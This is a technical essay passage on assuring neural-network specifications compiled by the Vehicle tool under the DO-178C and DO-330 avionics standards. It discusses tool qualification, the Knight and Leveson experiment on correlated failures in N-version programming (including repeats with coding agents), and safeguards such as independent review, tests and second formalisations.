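In DO-178C, verification "with independence" means that a tool or someone other than the developer does the checking. This doesn't require a second copy of the requirement. In ordinary software, programmers and testers normally work from the same document, so a mistake in it can reach both the code and the tests. But each of them has to interpret the document, and one may notice a problem. With Vehicle, an engineer turns the requirement into precise conditions only once.

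DO-330, the companion standard on software tools, addresses the same risk. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that when tools both produce an output and verify it, a single error must not affect both functions. Separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches can achieve this. Shared components such as libraries are a concern, and Vehicle's type-checker is one such component.

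According to Rapita Systems, which supplies avionics software tools, a tool must be qualified, or shown to be reliable enough, when it achieves a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. The required qualification level depends on the errors the tool could make and on the software's level, and TQL-1 is the strictest. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises both standards as an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one.

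| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output is part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A generator that writes an autopilot's source code belongs in the first row. Vehicle's query compiler and Marabou could miss an error, so they belong in the third row, or in the second if the engineer skips some tests because of the proof. Vehicle's loss compiler needs no qualification if the engineer relies only on the verifier's result.

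At level C, the second and third rows both give TQL-5. The draft aviation standard for machine learning goes no higher than level C, so TQL-5 would be enough for a verifier if regulators apply the same table to networks. A user can reach TQL-5 without any data from the tool's developer. According to Pothon, the main steps are to write down what the tool must do, show that it does this in the user's own environment, and analyse its known problems. Marabou's known problems would include the false counterexamples that Troxell and colleagues found.

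Qualification would reduce the risk of the compiler bug but would not prevent the wrong rescaling. Pothon sums up what qualification establishes for a code generator as "What is in the model is in the code", so a fully qualified Vehicle would still copy −4 to 4 correctly into both the training loss and the verifier query.

### How separately written versions fail

The case for two hand-written versions of a requirement depends on their writers making different mistakes. N-version programming relies on a similar assumption. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer.

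Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program from the same document, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

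Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Their formula gives about 126 such tests if the versions failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Attending different universities didn't prevent shared failures. One version failed 323 times, and a version from the other university failed on all of those tests.

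The same data show why a second version is useful. There were 16,461 tests on which at least one version failed, and on 92 per cent of them only one did, so comparing that version with any other would have exposed the failure. More than half of these single failures came from one weak version. Two versions that fail on the same test may still give different wrong answers, which a comparison would also reveal.

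Knight and Leveson tested only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming never works. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that failures in life-critical systems must be so rare that no experiment could establish that versions fail independently.

AI systems can now easily write a second version, but they share mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents. The 48 versions that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

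In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain in reliability it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. If one model writes both the loss and the query, the two therefore can't be relied on to expose each other's mistakes.

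### The case for one text

Some of the faults that only one of Knight and Leveson's programmers made were simple slips, such as typing `y[i]` for `y[j]`. Comparing two versions is good at finding such slips. When engineers write a loss and a query by hand, many slips would occur in translating the requirement into each format. Vehicle does this translation for them, so a single source avoids many of the errors that a second version would catch. It does not protect against a slip in the specification itself, such as swapping `now` and `before`.

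Writing the loss and the query by hand also introduces errors, including the mismatches between training and verification objectives that Cordeiro and colleagues report. Often the only sign of a mismatch is that the network fails verification. Networks fail for many other reasons, so an engineer may blame the training or the verifier.

Daggitt and colleagues also rely on review by domain experts. Because the specification is in metres, an automotive engineer could recalculate the limit as 1.25 and see that 1.75 is wrong. Few people could do the same with a query thousands of lines long.

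The wrong rescaling is harder to find this way. The formula (r + 4) / 8 looks reasonable, and a reviewer can see the mistake only by comparing the formula with the sensor software.

### Safeguards

The best safeguard depends on where the mistake is.

| Safeguard | Wrong rescaling | Limit of 1.75 | Bug in shared compiler code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the specification | Only if the reviewer also reads the sensor software | Yes, if the reviewer repeats the derivation | No |
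| Tests based on the original requirement | Yes, if they run the car's own software | Probably | Probably |
| Second formalisation | Yes, if its author uses the sensor team's documents | Yes, if its author derives the limit afresh | Yes, if a different tool compiles it |
| System-level proof | No | Yes | Only if the export has the same bug |
| Verified compiler | No | No | Yes |

Tests take little effort and can reveal all three mistakes, as long as their expected answers don't come from the specification. DL2's loss is a convenient way to mark tests as passed or failed, but here it would contain the same mistake as the queries. The tests should instead check whether the car stays on the road. In a simulation with evenly distributed wind shifts and sensor errors, the controller with the limit of 1.75 leaves the road on about 1.5 per cent of steps, so a short run would reveal the mistake.

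To check the rescaling, an engineer only needs to run a known distance through the car's software. At 3 metres the result is 0.8 instead of 0.875. At 0 metres both formulas give 0.5, so a test on the centre line alone would miss the mistake.

In a second formalisation, another engineer writes the specification again. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that mathematically checked two independent formal specifications for consistency before anyone wrote the program. For the car, a solver could look for a case that one specification allows and the other forbids, without involving a network. If the second specification uses −5 to 5, one such case is an output of −1.5 when both inputs are 0.8. The output plus the forecast is 0.9 under the first specification, which is allowed, and 1.5 under the second, which isn't.

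The second author must work separately from the first. In another experiment that Knight and Leveson mention, one person wrote the specifications in all three languages, so only the notation was independent.

A second tool can also reveal errors in the first. *The CAISAR Platform* restated the ACAS Xu properties in physical units and ran them through several verifiers. Marabou's Python interface returned counterexamples for three properties that should have had none. CAISAR writes its numbers in double precision while the networks use single precision, so rounding may have contributed.

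A system-level proof checks the specification's numbers against a model of the whole system. In the drug-dosing case study, the specification contains approximate values for exponentials that Vehicle can't calculate exactly. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq that these approximations are safe bounds on the true values. The proof would have failed if an engineer had mistyped one of them so that it was no longer a safe bound.

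Independent review is worthwhile even for a document its authors trust. Knight and Leveson had corrected their requirements after an earlier experiment and believed that none of the shared faults came from unclear wording. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same document to their coding agents and traced many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially difficult passages.
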